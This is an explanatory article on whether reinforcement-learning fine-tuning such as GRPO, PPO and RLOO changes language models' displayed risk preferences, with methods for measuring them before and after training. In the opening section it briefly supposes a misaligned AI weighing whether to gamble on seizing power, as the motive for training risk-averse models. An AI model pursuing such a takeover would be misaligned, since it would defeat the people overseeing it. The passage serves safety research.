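# Does reinforcement-learning fine-tuning change language models' risk preferences?

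## Risk preferences, reinforcement learning and group-relative rewards

A risk preference is a tendency to favour or avoid uncertain options. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure 40 dollars and a coin flip that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. An option's expected value is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability, which is 50 dollars for the flip. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value and takes the flip. A risk-averse agent will give up some expected value to be safe, and may well take the 40 dollars. A risk-seeking agent will give up some expected value to gamble, and might turn down even a sure 55 dollars.

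The certainty equivalent measures risk preference as the sure amount an agent finds exactly as good as a given gamble. Here it is 50 dollars for a risk-neutral agent, less for a risk-averse one, and more for a risk-seeking one. Someone who takes the sure 40 dollars has shown only that their certainty equivalent is no higher than 40.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open language models to be moderately risk-averse. They did this for safety, because a misaligned AI that dislikes risk would rather accept a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people than gamble on seizing far more. It is an open question whether ordinary reinforcement learning also changes risk preferences unintentionally, in particular the widely used kind that judges each response against other responses to the same prompt.

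### Two theories of risky choice

In expected utility theory the agent attaches a utility $u(x)$ to each payoff $x$ and compares options by their average utility:

$$EU=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),\qquad u(\mathrm{CE})=EU$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of payoff $x_i$, and the right-hand equation defines the certainty equivalent, CE. If $u$ is a straight line, the agent is risk-neutral. If $u$ is concave, it flattens as payoffs grow, so the second 50 dollars adds less utility than the first, and the agent is risk-averse. If $u$ is convex, it steepens as payoffs grow, and the agent is risk-seeking. None of these shapes is a mistake under the theory.

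Dhoot and colleagues used $u(x)=-e^{-0.01x}$, a concave function with constant absolute risk aversion, so the agent's existing wealth doesn't affect its choices. The coin flip then has an average utility of −0.684 and a certainty equivalent of about 38 dollars. The agent therefore takes the sure 40 dollars, but it would flip the coin if the sure offer were 5 dollars.

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, offered a different account, meant to describe how people really choose. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, and decision weights replace probabilities. In the value function $v$ that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe, each further dollar won adds less than the one before, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, and the curve drops faster below the reference point than it climbs above it. In a common form,

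$$V=\sum_i w_i\,v(x_i),\qquad v(x)=\begin{cases}(x-r)^{\alpha} & x\ge r\\ -\lambda\,(r-x)^{\alpha} & x<r\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reference point, $\alpha$ sets the curvature, and $\lambda$ greater than 1 is loss aversion: a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Suppose an agent already thinks of the 40 dollars as its own, so that $r=40$. The flip now offers a gain of 60 or a loss of 40. With no curvature, undistorted probabilities and $\lambda=2$, its value is 30 − 40 = −10, and the agent refuses. Move the reference point to zero and the same agent sees no losses at all and takes the flip.

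The weights $w_i$ add a separate distortion. A common choice for the weight on a single winning outcome is $p^{\gamma}/(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma}$. With $\gamma=0.6$, a 50% chance gets a weight of about 0.42 and a 5% chance gets about 0.13. This is one explanation for why people who avoid fair coin flips still buy lottery tickets.

Both theories give values, and real agents do not always pick the option they value more. Decisiveness, written $\beta$, measures how consistently they do. In the standard choice model,

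$$P(\text{gamble})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(V_{\text{gamble}}-V_{\text{sure}})}}$$

so that $\beta=0$ means choosing at random and a large $\beta$ means nearly always taking the better option by the agent's own lights.

Language models differ considerably in when they choose a gamble over a safe option. In one condition of *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5 nano gambled in 99.9% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and in 0.2% where it had the lower. GPT-4o mini took 83% of the better gambles and 54% of the worse ones, which could reflect a taste for risk or, just as easily, low decisiveness. When the options had equal expected value, so that a risk-neutral agent would have no reason to prefer either, GPT-5 nano gambled 14% of the time in the same condition and 44% in another. A trained model's *displayed risk preference* is its pattern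 of choices between described safe and risky options. It is called "displayed" because the pattern can depend on how the experimenter asks.

### From base model to reinforcement learning

A language model starts as a base model, trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three kinds.

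The model is first trained by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce good responses to a large set of instructions. Preference optimization then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model preferred. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses these pairs without reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model.

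In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, called rollouts, and training adjusts the model according to the reward each response receives. The reward may come from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score responses. It may also be a verifiable reward from an automatic checker, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Developers vary the order and proportions of these stages. Tülu 3, a fully documented open recipe, used about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 ran large-scale reinforcement learning early and followed it with another round of supervised fine-tuning. Lambert describes some 2026 recipes as broader still, including that of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose developers trained more than ten specialist models, each with its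 own reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one. If a finished model takes more or fewer gambles than its base model, any of several kinds of training might therefore be responsible.

Most of the reinforcement learning methods in use share one update, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a rollout (a sampled response), and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that rollout under a model with parameters $\theta$. $A$ is the advantage, an adjusted reward. Training samples a response, computes its advantage, and shifts the parameters in proportion to the advantage, making the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

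The simplest adjustment subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from each response's reward. A baseline that does not depend on the response being scored makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction.

### Four advantages for one group of rewards

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the default method, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts future reward. This network is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not use a value model. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in that paper), subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards measured against the group in this way are called group-relative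 rewards, and the division is called standard-deviation normalization.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward, and does not divide by the standard deviation. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied it to language models. Mean-only GRPO is GRPO without this division. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this change in Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and also dropped a term that depends on response length.

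Suppose a trainer gives a model the opening choice four times and uses the winnings as the reward. Two responses take the sure 40. The other two flip the coin, and one wins 100 while the other gets nothing. The rewards are 40, 40, 100 and 0, with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of about 35.7. For PPO, assume the value model predicts 50 throughout.

| Method | Advantage of response $i$ | Each sure 40 | Flip that won 100 | Flip that won 0 |
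|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | $r_i-\hat V$ | −10 | +50 | −50 |
| RLOO | $r_i-\text{mean of the other rewards}$ | −6.7 | +73.3 | −60 |
| Mean-only GRPO | $r_i-\text{mean}(r)$ | −5 | +55 | −45 |
| GRPO | $(r_i-\text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$ | −0.14 | +1.54 | −1.26 |

The RLOO row is the mean-only row multiplied by 4/3. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give this factor as $G/(G-1)$ for a group of size $G$ and note that a change of learning rate absorbs it. GRPO's row has the same signs and proportions within this group, but GRPO recomputes its divisor for every group, so groups with different spreads are scaled differently.

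The same arithmetic applies to ordinary verifiable rewards. If one of four answers is correct, mean-only GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. If all four rewards are equal, every group-relative advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal. PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, which limits how far a single batch can move a response's probability.

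### The objective's attitude to risk and the model's

The group mean in the table is like the reference point in prospect theory, with responses above it resembling gains and responses below it resembling losses. The sure 40 is a small loss in this group, but it would have been a gain of 20 if both coin flips had come up tails. A model trained for long enough on rewards in this form might come to judge money relative to a reference point too.

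The comparison is incomplete because the standard update has no loss aversion. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, treat advantages literally as gains and losses, and point out that ordinary policy gradients handle them linearly and symmetrically. They had to add loss aversion by passing each advantage through a curve that flattens at the extremes and giving negative advantages a larger multiplier than positive ones. They did this to make models better at following instructions with several constraints, and tested the method on that task.

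The *risk attitude of the objective* and the risk preference a trained model displays are easily confused, but neither determines the other. The first is how a training rule values a spread of rewards compared with their average. The second is the model's preference among options described in a prompt, which may be in dollars, lives or hours of computing time.

Training that maximizes average reward is neutral about the spread of rewards, but it can still produce a risk-averse model if the reward is a concave function of the winnings. Suppose the reward for each choice is the utility $-e^{-0.01x}$, where $x$ is the winnings. The sure 40 then has a reward of −0.670 and the coin flip has an average reward of −0.684, so training will favour the sure 40.

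The training objective itself can also be risk-sensitive. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a risk-sensitivity parameter to GRPO. The main results are accuracies on mathematics problems, where the method raises the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct. These results do not show that the trained models prefer a gamble to a sure payoff.

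Dhoot and colleagues shifted models' displayed risk preferences using a training loss with no term for the spread of rewards. They gave a frozen copy of each model a description of a risk-averse character, then trained a second copy, without the description, to match the first copy's word probabilities on open-ended decision problems. Two-option menus with numerical probabilities were held out for testing. On these menus, the two Gemma models came close to matching the copies that had the description, while the two Qwen models moved much less.

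### The competing views

No known study trains the same model with and without group-relative rewards, holds the reward, data and tasks fixed, and then compares lottery choices. All claims about how group-relative rewards affect risk preferences are therefore inferred from related results.

One view is that subtracting a baseline does not change risk preferences, because the expected update is the same whatever the group mean is.

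Another argument is that dividing by the standard deviation has an effect because it changes how much each group counts, so training may reward different gambles. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found a related distortion. GRPO made models overconfident in predicting chance events, and removing the division eliminated the overconfidence.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue in *Humanline* that training objectives already contain a human-like attitude to risk, because the clipping in PPO and GRPO reproduces the way people distort probabilities. However, the "outcomes" in their theory are changes in the probability of text rather than payoffs.

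Another view is that changes in risk preferences depend mostly on the rewards, data and tasks, whatever the algorithm. In support of this, *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that risk-taking shifted after models were trained with DPO towards chosen utility functions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning gave Llama 3.1 8B a risk parameter of 0.00456, against a target of 0.0045.

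*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) raises the possibility that newer models look more risk-neutral because they have become better at applying a simple expected-value rule, so an apparent shift may not reflect a change in preference.

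## How to measure a language model's risk preferences before and after training

An experimenter can test each of these views by comparing two checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved before and after a stage of training. The experimenter gives both checkpoints the same choices and compares their answers. The usual methods are certainty equivalents, gain-loss tasks and binary choices between lotteries. These methods overlap considerably, but each can produce different kinds of errors.

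### Choices between lotteries

The simplest way to measure a language model's risk preferences is to have it choose many times between two options with known payoffs and probabilities. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* generated 10,000 pairs of lotteries with equal expected values, so that only the spread of payoffs could matter, and another 10,000 pairs whose expected values could also differ. It then fitted the choice model from the previous section to each language model's answers, using each option's average utility as its value.

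Economists call this a random utility model. The agent adds a random disturbance to the utility of each option and picks the option with the higher total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the model gives exactly this formula.

Language models suit this formula unusually well. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that when the answer is a single letter, this conversion is a random utility model. The logits act as utilities, and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, acts as the size of the disturbance. With an open model, an experimenter can therefore read the strength of a choice directly from the gap between the logits of A and B. The equivalence is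 purely mathematical, though, so experiments still have to test whether those logits follow any stable utility of the payoffs.

A single menu cannot separate risk preference from decisiveness. Suppose a model takes a coin flip for $100 over a sure $40 in 60% of trials. A risk-neutral agent values the flip at $10 more than the sure amount, so it would choose this way if its decisiveness $\beta$ were about 0.04 per dollar. A risk-averse agent with a certainty equivalent of $45 values the flip at $5 more, so it would need a $\beta$ of about 0.08. The experimenter needs menus that vary the payoffs enough to tell these agents apart.

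*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures risk preferences with 680 pairs of portfolios for each open model. It regresses the logit gap on the difference in expected return and the difference in average squared return, which grows with risk. The slope on expected return measures decisiveness. The risk parameter is the negative of the slope on squared return divided by the slope on expected return. Gemma 4 31B was almost forty times as decisive as Llama 3.1 8B (1.48 against 0.039), but its risk parameter was less than half as large (0.004 against 0.009). How often each model took the riskier portfolio would not, alone, separate these two differences.

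Some utility functions make the separation harder. With constant absolute risk aversion in the common form $u(x)=(1-e^{-\alpha x})/\alpha$, the utility gap between a sure $40 and the coin flip is 7.4 when $\alpha=0.05$ but only 0.1 when $\alpha=5$. If $\beta=1$, an agent with $\alpha=0.05$ takes the sure amount 99.9% of the time. An agent with $\alpha=5$ takes it only 52% of the time, so it looks almost indifferent even though it is far more risk-averse. Replacing the two utilities in the choice model with certainty equivalents avoids this problem, because the dollar gap between the options does not shrink as risk aversion rises.

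The fit of the utility function also needs checking. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* tried a wide range of utility functions on each model and tested the best one on held-out choices. The best function predicted 93.9% of choices correctly for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 69.6% for its base version and 60.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Guessing gets about half right. A risk parameter from a fit that poor is weak evidence of the model's preferences, so comparing it with the parameter of a later, better-fitted checkpoint would be misleading.

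### Certainty equivalents

A certainty equivalent is in the same units as the payoffs, and finding one does not require an assumption about the shape of the utility function. When the utility function is known, reversing it gives the answer directly. For the 50/50 gamble on $100 under constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 per dollar, the average utility of −0.684 from the previous section gives

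$$\mathrm{CE}=-100\ln(0.684)\approx 38$$

The $12 between this and the expected value of $50 is the agent's risk premium.

With a real model the experimenter has to find the switching point from choices. A price list does this by pitting one gamble against a ladder of sure amounts. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, the gamble in one set of tests paid 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, and the sure amount ran from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. Each comparison normally went to the model as a separate question, so that the rest of the ladder could not influence the answer, and half of the questions put the gamble first. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to the share of sure choices:

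$$P(\text{sure}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x)}},\qquad \mathrm{CE}=-\frac{b_0}{b_1}$$

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount $x$ at which the curve crosses 50%. The slope $b_1$ shows how sharply the model switches, which measures its decisiveness. The method assumes the model switches only once. When Qwen3-8B's choices did not move steadily toward the sure option as the sure amount grew, the researchers did not report the estimate.

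The spacing between the sure amounts in a price list limits what it can detect. The full-size GPT-5.6 had a certainty equivalent of 9.49 tokens, which the benchmark treats as perfectly risk-neutral even though the gamble's expected value was 10. A model that always takes the higher expected value, and takes the sure amount when the two are equal, refuses 9 tokens and accepts 10, so the fitted curve puts its switching point near the middle of that gap. In a related test, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 9.02 to 9.98. When a model switches this sharply, the list can't detect a change in preference smaller than one step unless the experimenter adds finer steps near the switching point.

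Bisection needs fewer questions. The experimenter offers an amount in the middle of the range, halves the range according to the answer, and repeats. Seven questions narrow a range of $100 to less than a dollar. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) uses data from 75 people who completed this kind of procedure for 165 gambles, with tables of sure amounts.

Bisection is less reliable when a language model answers inconsistently. If a model with a certainty equivalent of $38 happens to choose the gamble over a sure $50 on the first question, all the remaining questions will offer sure amounts above $50. A model that answers at random will produce estimates averaging $50, which makes it look risk-neutral. Training that only made the model more consistent could then move the estimate from $50 toward $38, and this could be mistaken for a change in risk preference,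 a problem discussed in a later section.

*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes a two-round search for certainty equivalents. In the first round, the model accepts or rejects sure amounts spaced by ratio. In the second, it accepts or rejects evenly spaced amounts between the last rejection and the first acceptance. GPT-4o frequently misread the size of the sure amounts when a gamble had a negative expected value, and the wide spacing made estimates for large payoffs less precise. After attempts to change its personality, the model sometimes accepted or rejected every amount, so there was no switching point to find.

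### Calculating a change and its interval

The following data are invented for illustration. Two checkpoints each choose between the 50/50 gamble on $100 and a sure amount, for seven different sure amounts. Each checkpoint answers every question 100 times, half of them with the options in reverse order. The table shows how many times each checkpoint took the sure amount.

| Sure amount | $10 | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $60 | $70 |
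|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6 | 14 | 31 | 55 | 77 | 90 | 96 |
| After training | 3 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 65 | 83 | 93 |

Logistic curves fitted to the two rows cross 50% at $38.0 and $44.0. The certainty equivalent has therefore risen by $6.0, which means the model has become less risk-averse. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the coefficient has fallen from 0.01 to about 0.0048. Both curves have a slope of about 0.10 per dollar, so the model's decisiveness has not changed.

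Each certainty equivalent has a standard error of about $1.03. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}=44.0-38.0=6.0,\qquad 6.0\pm1.96\sqrt{1.03^2+1.03^2}\approx[3.1,\ 8.9]$$

A bootstrap gives a similar interval without relying on this approximation. The experimenter uses the observed shares to simulate 100 new answers for each cell of the table, refits both curves, and records the difference between their certainty equivalents. The interval is the middle 95% of the differences from a few thousand repetitions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* reports bootstrap intervals for its differences between conditions. It also tests each difference by comparing the shares of sure choices at each step of the ladder, and makes the test stricter to account for the number of comparisons.

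The interval in the example covers only random variation in the model's answers to one wording of one gamble. If the experimenter uses several wordings and gambles, the bootstrap should resample those too, because answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence of how the model answers other prompts. The interval also excludes differences between training runs, which the experimenter can measure only by repeating the training.

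### Gain-loss tasks and three kinds of framing

Measuring loss aversion requires mixed gambles, in which the model can either win or lose. The experimenter can fix the loss in a 50/50 gamble and find the smallest gain that makes the model accept. An agent with a loss aversion of 2 and no curvature in its value function needs a gain of $20 to risk losing $10, and $200 to risk losing $100.

An agent can refuse mixed gambles without being loss-averse, because a concave utility function also makes losses weigh more than gains. In a 50-50 gamble, an agent with constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 requires a gain of about $11 to risk losing $10, and about $105 to risk losing $50. No gain is large enough for it to risk losing $100. At $50, this agent is almost indistinguishable from a loss-averse agent that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains and so requires $100. A gain-loss task at a single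 scale therefore cannot show which kind of agent the model resembles. Small stakes are the most informative, because the loss-averse agent still requires twice the possible loss while the other requires only slightly more than the loss.

Loss aversion can't be measured using gambles with only losses. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* that in these gambles the loss aversion parameter $\lambda$ multiplies the value of every option, so choices depend only on the product of $\lambda$ and the decisiveness parameter $\beta$. They therefore dropped $\lambda$ and fitted separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses. When both models were fitted to the same choices by the people in their experiment, the standard model gave a curvature parameter of 0.04, which implies extreme risk aversion, while the revised model gave 0.87, which is close to risk-neutral.

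Researchers use the word "framing" for several kinds of changes to a menu. One is *redescription*, which changes the wording but leaves every final outcome the same. For example, the experimenter might say that the model has received $100 and must now either lose $60 for certain or flip a coin to lose $100 or nothing. This is still the original choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100 or nothing. In a *shift*, the experimenter adds a constant to every payoff, and in a *sign flip*, the experimenter multiplies every payoff by minus one. Shifts and sign flips change what the agent stands to get, so it can choose differently without being inconsistent.

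The next table gives the certainty equivalent of the coin flip in each case for three idealized agents. The prospect-theory agent has a curvature of 0.88 and undistorted probabilities, and its reference point is the amount from which the prompt counts gains and losses. For the redescription, the certainty equivalent includes the initial $100.

| Version of the 50/50 gamble | Risk-neutral | Constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 | Prospect theory |
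|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 100 or 0 | 50 | 38 | 45 |
| Redescription: receive 100, then lose 0 or 100 | 50 | 38 | 55 |
| Shift by +100: 200 or 100 | 150 | 138 | 149 |
| Sign flip: −100 or 0 | −50 | −62 | −45 |

The cleanest test for a reference point is to take a choice between gains and redescribe the same final outcomes as losses from an initial $100. An agent that cares only about final outcomes should make the same choice under both descriptions, while a prospect-theory agent switches from risk-averse to risk-seeking. A model could also switch because it overlooked the initial $100, so the experimenter should ask it to state the final outcomes of each option.

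Adding the same amount to every payoff in a gamble shows how an agent's caution depends on what it already has. Under constant absolute risk aversion, such a shift moves the certainty equivalent by exactly the amount added. Under logarithmic utility, the risk premium for a 50/50 gamble between $100 and $200 is $8.60, but adding $1,000 to both payoffs reduces it to $1.10. A shift that turns some gains into losses also makes loss aversion relevant, so an experiment needs some shifts that keep all the payoffs positive and others that make some of them negative.

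Changing the gains in a choice to equal losses can show whether a model that avoids risk with gains seeks it with losses, as prospect theory predicts. The two options must have equal expected values, because otherwise a risk-neutral agent would also reverse its choice. For example, it would take a coin flip to win $100 over a sure gain of $40, but accept a sure loss of $40 over a coin flip to lose $100.

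Ge and colleagues made their loss menus by flipping the signs of the payoffs. Their measure of "frame consistency" is highest when a model's preference reverses exactly between the gain and loss versions, and they found that models trained for mathematical reasoning scored much higher than conversational models. A high score fits an expected-value rule, but it does not show that a model makes the same choices when the same outcomes are described differently. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion would take the safe option in both versions of a menu whose options have equal expected value, and would score zero even though its preferences are coherent.

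### What the Gemma-2-9B study measured

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) elicited certainty equivalents from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompt gave the model $100 and asked for the most it would pay to play a gamble with stated chances of winning $100, $50 or nothing. The model had to reply with only a number. The researchers repeated this for gambles covering the full range of probabilities.

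They also elicited preferences through 3,000 binary choices. After each choice, the gamble the model picked stayed on the menu and a new random gamble replaced the other. How often the model picked each gamble over many rounds gives a map of its preferences. This map was more detailed than the fairly coarse one from the stated prices. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory reproduced the map's overall pattern.

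Zhu and colleagues then recorded the model's activations while it judged the appeal of each gamble, and used regression to find a direction in those activations that predicted the elicited preferences. They used this direction to steer the model, which means adding it to or subtracting it from the activations during later choices and requires no training. Directions derived from either the stated prices or the binary choices made the model take more risks when added and fewer when subtracted. A direction built from lists of words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on choices.

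The steering tests used four menus: an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, a 5% chance of $100 against a sure $5, and the same two with losses instead of gains. The smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct chose the risky option in all four with 100% probability, and steering had a negligible effect on its choices. A model that already always chooses the risky option can become more risk-seeking without its choices on these menus changing, which is another reason to use a ladder of sure amounts.

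The study shows that changing a model's activations can change the risk preferences it displays, but it did not compare checkpoints from before and after training. It also used a price question rather than a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the two methods agree, at $38 for the coin flip on $100. An agent with loss aversion of 2 and no curvature would accept no less than $50 in place of the flip, but would pay only $33 to play it, because the price counts as a possible loss. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares two similar methods outside gambling: asking for the maximum price of an item and asking what price change would make two offers equally good. As the title indicates, the answers are inconsistent with one another. The experimenter should choose one method and use it for both checkpoints.

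### Why questionnaires are weaker evidence

The Grable-Lytton scale is a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to assess risk tolerance. Each answer earns between 1 and 4 points, and a higher total means greater tolerance. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* classed all six of its models as average, with scores between 22.7 and 27.8 under neutral prompts. The same models' lottery choices differed enough that fitting them required several utility functions.

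Part of the problem is that the scoring can mistake risk neutrality for risk tolerance. One item offers a choice of $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option earns the most points for risk tolerance, but it also has the highest expected value, at $5,000, so a risk-neutral agent would choose it. If training made a model better at calculating expected values, its score on this item could rise even if its risk preferences stayed the same.

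There is also direct evidence that what models report about their risk-taking can differ from what they do. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models and measured the effects on two questionnaires (not the Grable-Lytton scale) and two risk-taking games. Steering directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people clearly affected questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but behaviour in the games in none of 40. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games clearly affected behaviour in all 16 tests, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. A higher questionnaire score after training could therefore mean that only the model's description of itself has changed.

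Lottery choices are also imperfect, since a model's choices between hypothetical gambles may not predict what it does as an agent with real tools. But they at least measure its displayed risk preference directly.

### Controls for a before-and-after test

The experimenter should present every menu to both checkpoints in both orders. Many models favour a label or position so strongly that this bias can hide their preferences between the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Gemma 4 31B put nearly all its probability on one of two identical portfolios. If the bias is constant, averaging the logit gap between the two options over both orders removes it. Suppose the logit gap in favour of A is 1.5 when A is the gamble and 0.5 when A is the sure amount. The gap in favour of the gamble is then 1.5 in the first order and −0.5 in the second. The average, 0.5, is the preference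 for the gamble, and the remaining 1.0 is a preference for the letter A.

The gambles should use new numbers, because the choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000 appears so often in published work that a model may have learned the typical human answer. Ge and colleagues used menus that resembled the classic ones without copying them, such as a 33% chance of $100 against a 34% chance of $96. Randomly generated payoffs are even less likely to match published examples. They also make it easy to cover several scales, which is useful because risk aversion can depend on the stakes. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, the risk premiums of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 rose from about 5% of the gamble's expected value at $10 to roughly 15% at $10 million.

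Some menus should include a dominated option, one that is clearly worse than another, such as a 50% chance of $90 alongside a 50% chance of $100. A checkpoint that often picks the dominated option is not processing the menus correctly, so its other choices are weak evidence of its risk preferences. All twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* favoured the better option in similar tests. These menus should contain only two options, because adding a dominated option as a third choice changed the models' relative preference between the other two.

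The answer format must be the same for both checkpoints. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* used a chat prompt for instruction-tuned models and a plain-text template with sample answers for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This is a sensible way to get usable answers from each model, but differences between the models could come partly from the prompts. A before-and-after test can use the plain-text template for both checkpoints, then repeat the test with the chat format to see whether the result holds. The wording of the situation must also be the same, because it can change the answers. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent for a gamble worth 10 tokens was 9.60 when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person.

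Token probabilities are precise and take little compute to collect, but experimenters should check them against sampled answers. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the option letters, and an experimenter who rescales the probabilities of A and B to add up to one would miss this. Sampled answers also reveal refusals, which may not be random. On one task in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Experimenters should report invalid answers and refusals separately for each checkpoint, because leaving them out could create an apparent shift in risk preferences or hide a real one.

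Finally, each checkpoint should make the choices both with and without written reasoning. Early OpenAI models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* were closer to risk-neutral when they explained their thinking first. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to maximizing expected value, while asking for a mathematical explanation often partly reversed this. When a model reasons first, the probability of its final letter depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the experimenter has to sample many complete answers. If a shift appears only with written reasoning, training may have changed how the model reasons through the problem but not its immediate choices.

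## The view that subtracting a baseline leaves risk preferences alone

A policy-gradient theorist would not expect the baseline to change any of these measurements. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update, so training a model on the money it actually wins should favour the option with the higher expected value, however widely that option's payoffs vary.

### Why the baseline cancels

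Let $b$ be a baseline that is fixed before the model samples its response $y$. Its contribution to the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\left[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to one, so changing the parameters cannot change their sum.

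For the choice between a sure $40 and a coin flip for $100, let $p$ be the model's probability of flipping the coin, and let a single logit control $p$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for the flip and $-p$ for the sure amount, so the expected change in the logit is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(50-b)-(1-p)p(40-b)=10\,p(1-p)$$

Only the $10 difference in expected value remains. A coin flip that wins $1,050 or loses $950 also averages $50, so it would produce the same expected update. The baseline also cancels for the concave reward from the first section, so any risk aversion there comes from the reward.

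The proof covers PPO's value model and RLOO's average of the other responses. It also covers a running average for each prompt, if the average uses only earlier responses. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) lists SPO, a method that maintains such statistics.

The group mean in GRPO needs one more step, because it includes the reward of the response being scored. Let $b_i$ be the mean of the other $G-1$ rewards, which is the RLOO baseline. Then

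$$r_i-\bar r=r_i-\frac{r_i+(G-1)b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i)$$

Including a response's own reward in the baseline therefore shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is three quarters in the earlier group of four. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) note in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that the resulting gradient estimate is biased, but that its expectation is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the true gradient. The expectation points in the right direction, and with 64 responses it is less than 2% too short.

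Bereket and Leskovec derive the same factor for questions whose answers depend on chance. In their simulation, models trained with PPO, RLOO and mean-only GRPO predicted probabilities that differed from the true frequencies by an average of 0.005 or less. This is evidence that centring does not distort how models learn about chance events, although the models predicted outcomes rather than choosing gambles.

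*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) directly tested how the baseline affects language models by replacing GRPO's group mean with a constant. With a baseline of 0, only correct answers changed the model, and with a baseline of 1, only wrong answers did. On science questions, both versions reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as ordinary GRPO, whether they trained on 8 examples or 1,024. The researchers note that in earlier work on mathematics, learning only from wrong answers had an advantage, mainly when models had several attempts. Neither result concerns risk preferences.

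The proof also requires the responses to come from the model being trained. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tested taking responses from a separate distribution that mostly produced bad ones, with that distribution's average reward as the baseline. The model quickly learned to write low-reward responses, because a bad response still scored higher than an average of worse ones. A higher baseline helped. GRPO also departs from this condition, though less so, when it makes several updates from one batch of rollouts.

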